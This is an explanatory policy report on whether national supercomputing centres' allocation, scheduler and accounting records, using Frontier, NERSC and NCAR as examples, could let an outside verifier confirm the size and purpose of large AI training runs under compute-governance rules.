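# Can Supercomputing Centres' Accounting Records Verify Large AI Training Runs?

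## What a verifier needs to know and what a supercomputing centre records

National supercomputing centres are publicly funded facilities that give scientists time on very large computers. Each centre's accounting software records who used which processors, for how long and under which approved project.

Verification of AI development is a newer concern. Some governments have adopted rules for AI models above a certain size, and researchers have begun to study how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. In both cases, an outsider has to check whether a developer's declaration is true. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the two parties the Prover and the Verifier, borrowing the terms from computer security. The Prover may be a company or a whole government, and the Verifier a government body or a third party.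 A supercomputing centre's accounts are an obvious thing for a verifier to request, since they already exist and cover the same general kind of chip that trains AI models. Their value as evidence depends on what they contain and who writes them.

### Large training runs

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit a large body of data, and a training run is one such process from start to finish. A small run fits on a single computer, but a run for a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), working in parallel for months. Baker and colleagues set their threshold for "large-scale" use at about this level, the amount of calculation that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over multiple months.

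The usual measure of a run's size is its compute, the total number of arithmetic steps that the machine performs. One step, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Manufacturers publish a peak rate, and real programs reach only part of it; that part is the utilisation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of cloud companies, puts the pieces together like this:

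compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40 per cent utilisation for thirty days, perform about 10^25 FLOP. This is the European Union's threshold for a large run, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains. A former US reporting rule set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The largest known run, for the model Grok 4, exceeded both, at about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

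Regulators chose compute because it roughly tracks what a model can do and because a developer can estimate it before the run begins. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check hardware use without seeing the model. They warn, however, that the link between compute and capability has weakened as training methods have changed.

Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service gives a great many answers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of models. A company's total compute therefore sets an upper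 limit on the size of its largest training run but is a poor guide to the run's actual size. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about the customers of cloud companies.

The line between training and inference is less clear than the definitions suggest. Heim and colleagues divide a model's life into design, training proper, enhancement (further training, usually on less data) and deployment. Some current methods train a model on the results of playing against itself, or on data written by another model, so a good part of the "training" is inference. Erben and colleagues describe the boundary as dissolving. A verifier who wants a single number for a run must first decide which of this work counts.

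Scientific simulation is the older use of these machines. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells and computes the state of each cell at successive moments. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists climate, fusion, molecular dynamics and AI among the main applications of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Simulations commonly need double precision, which uses 64-bit numbers. AI training can use less precise numbers, often 16-bit, which a chip built for AI can process several times faster. So a FLOP count means little without the number format.

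A verifier cannot tell from the type of chip whether a job was AI training, because the same GPUs also run other kinds of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, concludes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

### A national centre in outline

Frontier serves as the example here. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* lists 9,856 compute nodes. Each node is a server with one conventional processor and four AMD accelerators. Each accelerator contains two GPUs, so a node has eight and the whole machine has nearly 79,000. The theoretical peak in double precision is about 2×10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, a calculation of 10^25 FLOP would occupy all of Frontier for about 58 days, and one of 10^26 FLOP for about 19 months. These times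 are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because lower precision would make AI training faster and no real program runs at the peak.

Users reach the machine through a few shared login nodes, where they write programs and submit jobs. A job requests a number of nodes for a certain time and specifies the program to run on them. The scheduler, software called Slurm, queues the job until enough nodes are free, then starts it and stores a record of it. A processor or GPU usually serves one job at a time, according to Virginia Tech's *Slurm Overview and Quick Reference*. This makes it easier to trace an hour of a chip's time to a particular user.

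Every user at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility belongs to an approved project. Projects apply through one of several programmes and receive an allocation of computing time. The unit on Frontier is the node-hour, one node for one hour. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, signs an agreement and approves each person who asks for an account. Projects win the largest awards through an annual competition. A typical project under the director's own, smaller programme gets 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours, equivalent to one and a half to two hours of the whole machine. Even if the nodes ran at ten times their double-precision peak, 20,000 node-hours would yield about 1.4×10^23 FLOP, a seventieth of the European yardstick. A verifier could therefore use the size of the award to rule out a very large run within such a project, provided the project kept to its allocation.

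For anything closer to the line, the verifier would turn to the job records. The manual page for SchedMD's *sacct*, the command that displays them, lists more than 120 fields, including the user, the account that the job ran under, the number and names of the nodes, the times of submission, start and end, the final state of the job and the energy it consumed. The energy figure is reliable only when the job had its nodes to itself. No field contains a count of FLOP or a purpose that anyone has checked. The job's name and comment are free text. Slurm stores the comment and the script that started the job only if the centre has turned on the setting for each, and a later command can change the comment. Oak Ridge tells users never to put sensitive information into job names or scripts, so the most sensitive projects will probably leave the least informative text.

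### Four tests

Baker and colleagues started from a distinction used by nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check separately whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. For a computing centre's records, the problem divides into four questions.

**Does the record show the size of a run?** Slurm's fields give the number of chips and the time, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak rate, but neither gives utilisation, which the formula also needs. A long run may need many jobs, and some jobs fail and go back into the queue. If several records share one job number, *sacct* shows only the latest unless the user requests duplicates, so adding up the default output would miss the earlier attempts.

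**Does it show the purpose?** "Purpose" can mean whether the job was AI work, whether it was training or inference, or which model it trained and on what data. The project's proposal bears on all of these, but it is the user's own account, written before the work began. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can probably tell training from inference with technical data that many of them already collect. They are much less hopeful about finer detail. To learn what data went into a model, a provider would currently have to inspect the customer's confidential code and data.

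**Do the records cover all use?** Accurate job records are of limited help if some chips did work outside the scheduler. To check for this, a verifier needs a trustworthy total to compare the records with, and even published totals can disagree. Oak Ridge's page for new users lists 9,408 nodes for Frontier, while the user guide lists 9,856, a difference of 3,584 GPUs. Presumably the machine has grown and one page has not been updated. Nothing suggests concealment, but an inspector would have to resolve the discrepancy before using either figure. A centre's records also cover only that centre, so finding out whether a hidden data centre exists elsewhere would require other methods.

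Researchers call this kind of check "compute accounting", but they use the term in two senses. Heim and colleagues introduced it for estimating how much compute one customer consumed on a given cluster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* uses it the same way and proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total to the US export-control agency twice a year. Baker and colleagues, including Heim, use it more broadly to mean showing that permitted activities account for all large-scale use of AI compute. Here, compute accounting means checking that declared uses add up to all the compute a facility used, while usage accounting means a centre's routine metering of jobs and charging of them to projects. Compute accounting in this broader sense depends on the estimates for individual users, because errors in those estimates carry over into the total.

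According to SchedMD, only the administrator's account can read or write Slurm's log file by default. The centre's operator therefore controls the evidence, and a verifier who receives a copy needs some reason to believe that nobody altered it first.

A declaration need not always pass all four checks. If a developer wants to prove that a particular run took place as described, the rest of the machine's work hardly matters. It is much harder to prove that no other large run took place, because that claim fails if any part of the machine's time is unexplained. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would exploit the weakest check, so for this second claim one weak check makes the others less useful.

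### Who runs the machine and who uses it

The main reason to trust a national centre's records is that the operator and the user are usually separate bodies. The company UT-Battelle manages Oak Ridge for the US Department of Energy (Hagerty, 2024, *Slurm on Frontier*), and the laboratory's computing facility runs Frontier. The users come from universities, companies and other laboratories, and their institutions sign an agreement with UT-Battelle. An ordinary user cannot edit the log. The operator has little to gain from recording a job as smaller than it was, and the user, who draws on a limited budget, has good reason to complain if the record is too large. Records that two parties with different interests both rely on deserve more weight than records one party keeps about itself. The separation is not perfect, since scientists at the national laboratories can also apply for time.

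The figures below for AI developers' compute are Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | Main owner of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
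| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | The company itself |

Three of the five work mainly on machines that belong to their own corporate family. The same management is responsible for the training run, the scheduler and the logs, so an outsider who asks for the records is asking the developer to vouch for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything, and Epoch AI names the cloud companies that supply them. This arrangement looks more like Oak Ridge's, except that the operator makes its money from the customer. Heim and colleagues note that some developers have exclusive partnerships with their providers. They want any oversight scheme to cover internal use too, so that a company cannot avoid oversight by saying it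 is not a customer.

The separation between operator and user at a national centre offers some protection against a user who misdescribes a job. It offers much less against a government that wants the job misdescribed, which matters for agreements between states. The operator works for that government, so in Baker and colleagues' terms the operator and the user would then both belong to the Prover.

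## How centres allocate, meter and charge computing time

Before running a job at a national centre, a user tells the operator in writing what the work is for and roughly how big it will be. The centre then meters the work, bills the project and expects a report on the results. These documents come from different people at different times, so a verifier can check one against another. But they do not all measure the same thing, and the bill, though the easiest to read, is a poor guide to how much hardware a project used.

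### From proposal to award

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is the annual competition for the largest awards on two US machines: Frontier, and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, explain what an application must contain. The narrative of up to 15 pages must state how many exploratory runs are planned, on how many nodes and for how many hours, and give the same details for the big runs and the analysis afterwards. A compulsory milestone table lists the node-hours for each stage, the number of nodes in a production-size run, the software, the tasks and the expected dates. Applicants with AI projects must also describe their training data and list their software frameworks.

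A verifier could use such a table to predict the pattern of jobs and compare it with the scheduler's records. A run much bigger than anything in the plan would need explaining. Some detail will be missing, because applicants must keep proprietary and export-controlled information out of the proposal. INCITE does accept proprietary projects, at full cost, and their proposals are likely to be the vaguest about the model.

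Panels of outside scientists judge each INCITE proposal's merit and whether the requested time is reasonable. Some proposals also go to a separate panel on data and AI. Staff at the centres check that the code is ready for the machine, a committee of the centres' managers selects the projects, and the US Department of Energy (DOE) must approve each one. INCITE accepted 75 of the 142 proposals it received for 2026. Applicants asked for 2.2 times as much Frontier time as INCITE had to allocate, which makes it harder to win approval for a padded request. The panels judge science, however, and the centres vet users for security separately.

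The average 2026 award on Frontier was 827,000 node-hours, equivalent to three and a half days on the whole machine. If nodes run at ten times their double-precision peak, the generous assumption made earlier, this comes to about 6×10^24 FLOP. INCITE expects awards of up to 2 million node-hours, and occasionally more. An award of 2 million would give about 1.5×10^25 FLOP. The size of the award can therefore rule out a run above the European threshold in a typical discretionary project, but not in the largest INCITE projects.

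### How the programmes compare

INCITE receives up to 60 per cent of the time on Frontier and Aurora. Berrill and colleagues say the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which DOE runs itself, receives 30 per cent and the centres' directors receive 10 per cent. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27 gives ALCC's share as 10 to 30 per cent of each machine. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California, another DOE centre, gives most of its time to research that DOE's science offices select, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*.

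| Programme | Share of time | Who makes the award | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE (Frontier, Aurora) | Up to 60% | The centres' managers, guided by outside panels | Scientific impact and need for a very large machine |
| ALCC (Frontier, Aurora) | 30% | DOE's computing research office | Relevance to DOE's mission |
| Director's discretion (Frontier, Aurora) | 10% | Each centre's director | Preparation for bigger competitions, new users, partnerships |
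| Mission science (NERSC) | 80% | DOE programme managers | Interest to a DOE science office |
| ALCC (NERSC) | 10% | DOE's computing research office | Relevance to DOE's mission |
| Director's reserve (NERSC) | 10% | NERSC | Strategic value |

An ALCC applicant must already have funding and must name a programme manager or sponsor, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*. A verifier could consult this person, who is outside both the project and the centre and ought to know what the work is, although they will often be a government official too.

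A programme's name is little help in deciding whether a job was AI training. INCITE and ALCC both accept simulation, data analysis and AI projects. NERSC issued a separate AI for Science call for 2026, but that call also offered up to 20,000 CPU node-hours per project for preparing public datasets.

The National Science Foundation funds other centres, some of them much smaller, such as the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado. NCAR lists four categories of award for its own researchers, which total about 860,000 GPU-hours a year on its Derecho machine. Frontier could supply that many in less than a day.

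### Awards are not ceilings

Projects often use more than their award with the centre's permission, so a verifier cannot treat an award as an upper limit on use. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) reports that INCITE projects consumed 43.4 million node-hours on Frontier in 2024 against an allocation of 38.8 million. Because INCITE usage had been slightly behind schedule for much of the year, Oak Ridge stopped penalising INCITE projects from October for exceeding their allocation, as long as they stayed below 125 per cent of it. Projects that INCITE did not renew also got a thirteenth month to finish.

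Discretionary awards on Frontier averaged about 28,800 node-hours in 2024, but individual awards ranged from 5,000 to 500,000 or more. INCITE, ALCC and the discretionary programme together accounted for 69.0 million of the 72.5 million node-hours that jobs used on Frontier that year. The other 3.5 million presumably went mostly to staff and vendors. Even a complete set of proposals from the three programmes would contain no plan to compare with that use.

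NERSC charges jobs to a project's allocation until it runs out. After that, the project can still run jobs in a low-priority queue called "overrun", for which NERSC charges nothing. In Canada, an allocation of processors is a target for a group's average use, not a maximum, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling*. When demand is low, the scheduler may let a group exceed its target, and the only consequence is a lower priority for a while afterwards.

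### Oak Ridge's tracking system

Once a project has its award, the centre must give its members access to the machine and enforce the project's limits. Oak Ridge does this with the Resource Allocation Tracking System (RATS), as Barlow (2025) describes in *Employing a Software-Driven Approach to Scalable HPC System Management*. The laboratory runs more than 30 systems for thousands of users and projects. Under manual administration, a person creates each user, group and directory by typing commands or running a script that bundles them.

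Barlow lists four problems with this. Repeated manual set-up causes errors, and the settings on different machines become inconsistent over time. There are many kinds of setting to manage, from file systems to the scheduler. Urgent changes, such as ending an allocation or a user's access, take too long. There is also no audit trail to show who changed what and when. The missing audit trail matters most to a verifier, who may need to know months later why a certain user had access on a certain day.

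In 2012, RATS replaced a collection of older programs and scripts. Researchers now apply through a website, MyOLCF. An administrator reviews each application and applies the centre's policies. The software then configures the scheduler for the project, creates its storage and sets up its members' accounts. The computers fetch their settings from the central database, so an administrator can set a limit once for every machine.

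A companion tool, RATS Report, collects data on jobs and storage and tracks how quickly each project uses its hours. Barlow lists help with auditing among its functions. Abraham and colleagues report that Oak Ridge tracks node-hours for each job and can total them by programme, project, user and machine.

Oak Ridge thus has one record of what each project had permission to do and another of what ran. A job under an expired project, for example, would show up as a mismatch. But the centre controls both records, so their agreement does not protect against a dishonest operator.

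### What a job costs

After a job ends, the centre works out how much to deduct from the project's allocation. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* gives the formula for Perlmutter, the centre's supercomputer:

charge = nodes × elapsed hours × queue factor × machine factor

The machine factor allows for differences in performance between types of node and is currently 1 for all of Perlmutter. The queue factor depends on a job's priority. A regular job has a factor of 1 and a premium job a factor of 2, which rises to 4 once the project has used 20 per cent of its allocation on premium jobs. If users let NERSC interrupt their jobs after the first two hours, it charges them a quarter of the normal rate for GPU nodes from then on.

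NCAR's formula for Derecho is simpler. According to its *Managing your allocation*, the charge is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours and a priority factor, which is 0.7 for economy, 1.0 for regular and 1.5 for premium.

Suppose that a job holds 50 nodes, with four GPUs each, for 24 hours. It occupies 50 × 4 × 24 = 4,800 physical GPU-hours, whichever queue it went through. The charges look like this:

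| Centre and queue | Factor | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| NCAR economy | 0.7 | 3,360 GPU-hours |
| NCAR regular | 1.0 | 4,800 GPU-hours |
| NCAR premium | 1.5 | 7,200 GPU-hours |
| NERSC overrun | 0 | Nothing |
| NERSC interruptible | 1, then 0.25 | 375 node-hours |
| NERSC regular | 1 | 1,200 node-hours |
| NERSC premium | 2 or 4 | 2,400 or 4,800 node-hours |

A verifier who does not know the queue can only guess how many physical GPU-hours a charge represents. At NCAR, a charge of 7,200 GPU-hours could represent 4,800 physical hours at premium priority, 7,200 at regular or nearly 10,300 at economy. At NERSC, a charge of zero could represent any amount of overrun use.

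NERSC's discount for big jobs is even more awkward, because it applies to the kind of job a verifier would be looking for. NERSC charges regular GPU jobs on 128 or more nodes at half the usual rate. It charges 3,048 node-hours for a day-long job on 127 nodes, but only 1,536 for one on 128 nodes. Anyone who ranked projects by their charges would put a project that ran the larger job well below one that ran the smaller job.

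Charging rules also change, and manuals are not always updated to match. NERSC's page gives an example in which an interruptible job on three CPU nodes for four hours is charged 6 node-hours. Under the rates in the tables on the same page, with the first two hours at the full rate, the charge would be 9 node-hours. Presumably the example predates the current rule. To reconstruct an old charge, a verifier would need the rule in force at the time.

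Canada's national clusters weight each model of GPU differently in their accounts. The weight combines single-precision speed (40 per cent), half-precision speed (40 per cent) and memory (20 per cent). On the 2025 scale, an Nvidia A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory counts as 4.0 units, an H100 as 12.2 and an old P100 as about 1. This is a reasonable way to share out mixed hardware, but the units do not convert into FLOP at a fixed rate. The Alliance points out that an A100 does half-precision calculations about 30 times as fast as a P100, although it counts for only four times as much. The same number of units could therefore represent 7.5 times as much AI training on an A100 as on a P100.

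All of these adjustments have sensible purposes, such as shortening queues or encouraging big jobs. The simplest remedy is to ask for the physical hours rather than the charged ones. According to NERSC's *Iris Guide for Users*, the centre's accounting website already displays raw node-hours next to charged ones, along with the average factor between them.

### Paying for idle hardware

Even the raw hours measure how much hardware a job held and for how long, not how much work it did. NERSC gives the example of a job that reserves 100 nodes but computes on only one. NERSC charges the project for all 100, but only for the time the job ran, even if the user requested more.

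NCAR does the same in Derecho's main queue. A job that requests 18 processor cores on each of two nodes is charged the same as one that uses all 256 cores, because no other job can use the rest. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, which runs the DeltaAI machine, charges one unit per hour for each Nvidia GH200 chip. NCSA's *Job Accounting* gives the example of a job that requests one GPU but so much memory that the scheduler has to set aside two, and the job is charged for both. The Canadian clusters also count the hardware that a job kept from other users when they calculate priority.

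The raw hours therefore set only an upper limit on what the job computed. Still, the rule helps a verifier, because the accounts record every GPU a user holds, even if it looks idle. If centres charged only for busy chips, they would have to measure activity reliably, which is harder.

The hours a centre charges can still differ from the hours that jobs ran. At NERSC, a user can reserve a block of nodes in advance, and the centre charges them for the whole block, including the time when nodes are rebooting or no job is running. Refunds can instead remove the charge for computing that took place. NCSA considers refunds for jobs that failed for reasons beyond the user's control, and such a job may have kept its GPUs busy for many hours before it failed. NCAR shows refunds in a project's account history, so somebody with access to that history could add the hours back, which they couldn't do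 from the final balance alone.

### The job record

The scheduler records a job before the centre applies any discount or refund. Slurm's record is unusually long, but the core fields are much the same elsewhere, for example in Purdue University's list for its Anvil machine.

| Question | What a typical record holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the job? | User and project | Proof that the project is what its proposal described |
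| How much hardware? | Number and names of the nodes | How busy the chips were, and in what number format |
| For how long? | Submission, start and end times | A link to other jobs in the same training run |
| How did it end? | Exit state | What the job produced |
| What was it for? | Job name | Operations performed, model, data, and any purpose beyond the user's own label |

Comparing records from two centres takes care because they can use the same term for different quantities. In the public data from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), "walltime" is the time the user requested, and a separate field gives the time the job ran. At Purdue, "wall time" is the time the job ran. The sample values in Argonne's documentation are 14,400 seconds requested and 12,590 seconds used, so using the requested time would overstate that job's running time by 14 per cent. The number of nodes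 can also differ from the number requested. For example, Argonne's scheduler might give 512 nodes to a job that asked for 500.

The project field is accurate only if the user chooses the right project, and many researchers belong to several. NERSC charges a CPU job to the user's default project unless the user names another, so a forgetful user can easily charge the wrong one. GPU jobs have no default, so the user has to name an account each time. This somewhat reduces the risk of error for AI training, which would run on the GPU nodes.

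NERSC's website holds somewhat more than the basic record. A job often launches several programs in turn, and a user can look up each one's working directory and arguments (the options typed after the program's name). The arguments might include a file name that hints at a model or dataset. Users write both the arguments and the job's name, but only the arguments have to be right for the program to work. NERSC is also experimenting with graphs of each job's memory use, power draw and processor activity.

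Accounting records connect a job to its purpose only indirectly, through the project. The standard record shows which project a job belonged to, and the proposal describes what that project intended to do, but nothing in the record ties the job to a specific milestone in the plan. If a project approved to train one model also trains a second of similar size, the user, project and node counts could all look normal.

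### Progress reports and unspent hours

While the project runs, its principal investigator sends INCITE a quarterly update that reports progress on milestones and lists publications. INCITE tracks changes of scope through the milestone table. Multi-year projects must apply for renewal each year, when reviewers check whether they met their milestones. An ALCC project must submit a report at the end of the year. All of this is evidence about purpose, but it comes from the same people who wrote the proposal. A published paper is stronger evidence than a progress report because other scientists can examine the result and ask whether the declared computing could have produced it.

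Centres monitor how quickly projects use their hours, mainly to avoid wasting computing time. The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets two dates for reducing allocations in the current ALCC year, which began in July. On 1 November 2026, a project that had used less than 10 per cent of its hours was liable to lose a quarter of what remained. On 1 March 2027, one that has used less than 25 per cent will lose half. NERSC compares each mission-science project's use with the quarterly estimates in its proposal and takes back some of the time if the project falls behind.

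Projects' actual use differs from their plans so often that a mismatch means little by itself. According to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, only 39.7 per cent of projects were on course by 1 October 2024 to use at least 90 per cent of their initial GPU award by the end of the year, and 23.9 per cent had already used that much. An inspector who treated every departure from the plan as suspicious would have to investigate most of the centre's projects.

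### What centres keep and publish

An investigation may begin long after a run has ended, so it matters how long the records survive. Some centres have kept them for many years. ALCF offers public job records for a series of Argonne machines, starting with Intrepid in March 2008. The records continue on Polaris, a smaller machine than Aurora. ALCF (2026) posted a Polaris file on 16 May 2026 that covers 1 January to that day. When Argonne's catalogue had data up to April 2025, it listed only machine status for Aurora, with no job records.

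The National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado has published job records for the entire life of its Eagle computer, from 2019 to 2024. The dataset contains about 13.8 million jobs, with the nodes, times and final state of each, and energy figures for the jobs that monitoring covered. It omits records of the individual steps within jobs, which might have revealed more about the programs.

Archives like these show that long-term storage is practical, but they do not oblige any centre to keep its original records, and anonymised copies do not replace those records. An agreement that relied on job records would need to set a minimum retention period for them, including the details that centres remove before publication.

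To conceal identities, NLR replaces the user, account and job name with coded strings, and Argonne replaces users and projects with numbers. Argonne gives a project the same number each time, so an outsider can add up everything the project ran without learning which project it was.

Project names are public elsewhere. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge facility, announced the 75 INCITE projects for the year, and its annual assessment lists every discretionary project. But the key that connects a named project to its jobs is not public. A verifier would have to get that key from the operator, along with enough of the original records to check that it is the right one.

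## How centres vet users, audit use and protect their logs

Every job record names a user and a project. Before relying on those fields, a verifier needs to know how the centre checked the user's identity, whether anyone compares the project's jobs with its stated purpose, and who could have changed the record afterwards. US centres publish a good deal about how they vet people, and federal guidance covers the protection of logs in detail, but there is much less on checking what a job did.

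### Who may use the machine

Abraham and colleagues explain that vetting at Oak Ridge starts with an export-control officer, who reviews the scope of work of every user project. Export controls are laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and know-how to foreign countries and people. The officer puts each project into one of three categories, which determine what happens next.

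| Category | Kind of project | What the principal investigator must do first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open fundamental research, with no proprietary or sensitive data and only the lowest level of export control | Sign an agreement |
| 2 | Proprietary data, sensitive subjects or stricter export controls, short of the rules for arms | Sign an agreement and take part in a security call |
| 3 | As category 2, but may also involve health or personal data, or fall under the rules for arms | Sign an agreement and take part in a security call |

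A company's private AI model would presumably fall into at least category 2, because its data and results are proprietary. A verifier who sees that category knows that an official read a description of the work before it began. But Oak Ridge also keeps such projects' sensitive information in a protected area, so the AI projects of most interest to a verifier may be the hardest to examine.

Each user needs the principal investigator's approval, an agreement between their institution and the laboratory, and proof of identity. A notary or a registrar chosen by the centre verifies this proof and the device that generates the user's login codes. Members of category 2 and 3 projects also sign rules on sensitive data.

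Applicants who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents need approval through the laboratory's Personnel Access System. For everyone else, the laboratory looks up the applicant and their institution in a commercial database of restricted parties. If there is a match, the export-control officer and the laboratory's Counterintelligence Office investigate and tell the centre whether to proceed. A foreign inspector who wanted an account would presumably need the same approval as other foreign applicants, which could matter under an agreement between states.

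NERSC's *Account Policies* describes a similar sequence in less detail. NERSC first vets the applicant, usually in less than a week, and then the project's principal investigator approves them.

These checks give a verifier good reason to think that a username belongs to a real, identifiable person, but weaker evidence of what that person will do with the machine.

The username is also misleading if people share accounts. NERSC disables all the usernames of anyone who shares one. The principal investigator or a project manager must then explain in writing why it happened and assure NERSC that it will not happen again, before NERSC decides whether to restore access. Logging in requires a second factor besides the password, which makes casual sharing less convenient.

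### Rules on use

Centres limit use to the approved project. An OLCF policy guide in force around 2013 restricted computers to work "within the scope of the approved project" and banned personal use. Penalties for misuse included loss of the user's account, loss of the project's allocation and legal action. Users had no expectation of privacy. The laboratory could monitor everything they did, open their files and pass what it found to investigators, without notice, until three years after their access ended. Current terms may differ, but terms like these could help a verifier who worked through the centre, because users would already have agreed to inspection.

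Software enforces part of the rule at NERSC, where an account must belong to an active project. If a principal investigator does not carry a user over into the new year, and the user has no other project, the user can log in to the computing systems for 14 more days but cannot submit jobs. For the next 60 days, the user can only retrieve data. The account then expires, and NERSC deletes the password 30 days later. A user who breaks the security rules can lose the account immediately.

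Purpose is harder to enforce this way. In principle, a centre could block all programs except those on an approved list. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this may be impractical on a research machine. Users write and compile their own software, so the list would need constant updating. Even a complete list would not prevent undeclared training, because the same AI program can train a permitted model or an undeclared one.

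Some centres collect evidence about the software people use. *High-Performance Computing Security*, an earlier NIST guide (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), describes scripts that staff may add to the tools that compile programs and submit jobs, to record which software libraries people use. A job that loaded a library made for training neural networks was probably AI work of some kind. The absence of such a library from the record is weaker evidence that a job was not AI work, because many users package their programs in containers, which bundle an application with the other software it needs. Some auditing tools cannot see inside them.

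Good security can also remove evidence. The 2024 guide recommends clearing GPUs and rebooting or checking nodes between jobs, so that one user's data does not leak to the next. An inspector who arrives after a training run has ended should therefore expect to find no trace of the model in the chips' memory, and would have only the records and any files the project kept.

### Financial, scientific and security audits

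Centres undergo several kinds of review that people loosely call audits, and a clean result in one of them says little about the others.

A financial audit checks whether an organisation has handled and recorded its money properly. At a supercomputing centre, an auditor might recalculate a paying customer's bill from the nodes and hours in the job record. This would help a verifier by testing whether the accounts agree with the underlying records. But it would not show whether the customer had trained a language model or simulated an aircraft wing, because the bill could be correct in either case.

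A scientific review assesses whether computing time was well spent. It takes place when reviewers decide whether to renew a project, and also across the whole centre in an annual operational assessment of its performance. For 2024, Abraham and colleagues count the publications that came out of Oak Ridge's machines, list those in high-impact journals and describe the main results, including an AI model, trained on Frontier, that identified synthetic versions of an enzyme. Such publications are the best evidence any of the three reviews produces of what the machines were used for, because they link a named machine to a particular model. However, reviewers start from the results that projects report, so they could easily miss an unreported model.

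A security audit checks whether a system is adequately protected. Every computer system operated for the US federal government needs an "authority to operate", a formal approval from a responsible official. To get it, the operator must get a security policy approved and then continuously monitor whether it works. Oak Ridge bases its policy on NIST's general catalogue of security controls and is accredited at the "moderate" level, which allows it to process proprietary and export-controlled data. When Abraham and colleagues wrote, Oak Ridge had only an interim authority, because the official who granted the previous one had retired and the successor wanted time to assess the policies. Oak Ridge expected a longer-term approval by the end of 2025.

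The annual assessment covers whether the centre's cybersecurity practices are effective, whether it has a valid security plan and authority to operate, and whether it complies with the rules on export controls and foreign visitors. ALCF's *2024 Operational Assessment Report* covers much the same topics in its security chapter, so they appear to be standard across the Department of Energy's leading centres.

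| Audit | Main question | Typical evidence | What it says about a job's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Did the centre handle and record money properly? | Bills, contracts, charges | Only which project paid |
| Scientific | Was the time well spent? | Progress reports, publications | What the researchers report having done |
| Security | Does the system have adequate protection? | Security plans, settings, event logs | Whether the user had permission to be there |

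None of these audits routinely checks that a job did what its project declared. The export-control review comes close, since an official reads the scope of work, but this happens before the project begins. The other vetting Abraham and colleagues describe concerns people and sensitive data, and it ends once the user has access.

One newer practice at Oak Ridge does look at AI work directly. The centre has developed a set of tools called Secure LLM Inspection and Malware Evaluation (SLIME), which lets security engineers spot-check its large file systems for signs of a break-in and for unwanted data in machine-learning datasets. Oak Ridge also plans to scan the large language models that users bring in. The aim is to find malicious or unsafe material, and a spot check covers only part of what is stored. Even so, the engineers can see which datasets and models are on the system. If they also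 had a project's proposal, they could check whether the files fit the description, which is close to what a verifier would want to know.

An outside verifier who wanted to add such a check would need people who know supercomputers. According to the draft overlay, security assessors get better results if they are familiar with these machines. Somebody used to office networks might not realise, for example, that it is normal for users to run programs nobody at the centre has seen before.

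### Where the logs are and who can change them

NIST's guide divides a supercomputer into four zones by function. The draft overlay, which adapts a general list of security controls to this type of system, recommends who should have access to each zone and which zones should get the most detailed logging.

| Zone | What happens there | Who can enter | Priority for logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | The scheduler runs and the centre stores its logs | Administrators | Highest |
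| Access | People log in and submit jobs | All authorised users and administrators | Second |
| Data storage | The system stores users' files | Administrators; users reach their files indirectly | Third |
| Computing | Jobs run | Administrators, and users on the nodes the scheduler gives them | Lowest |

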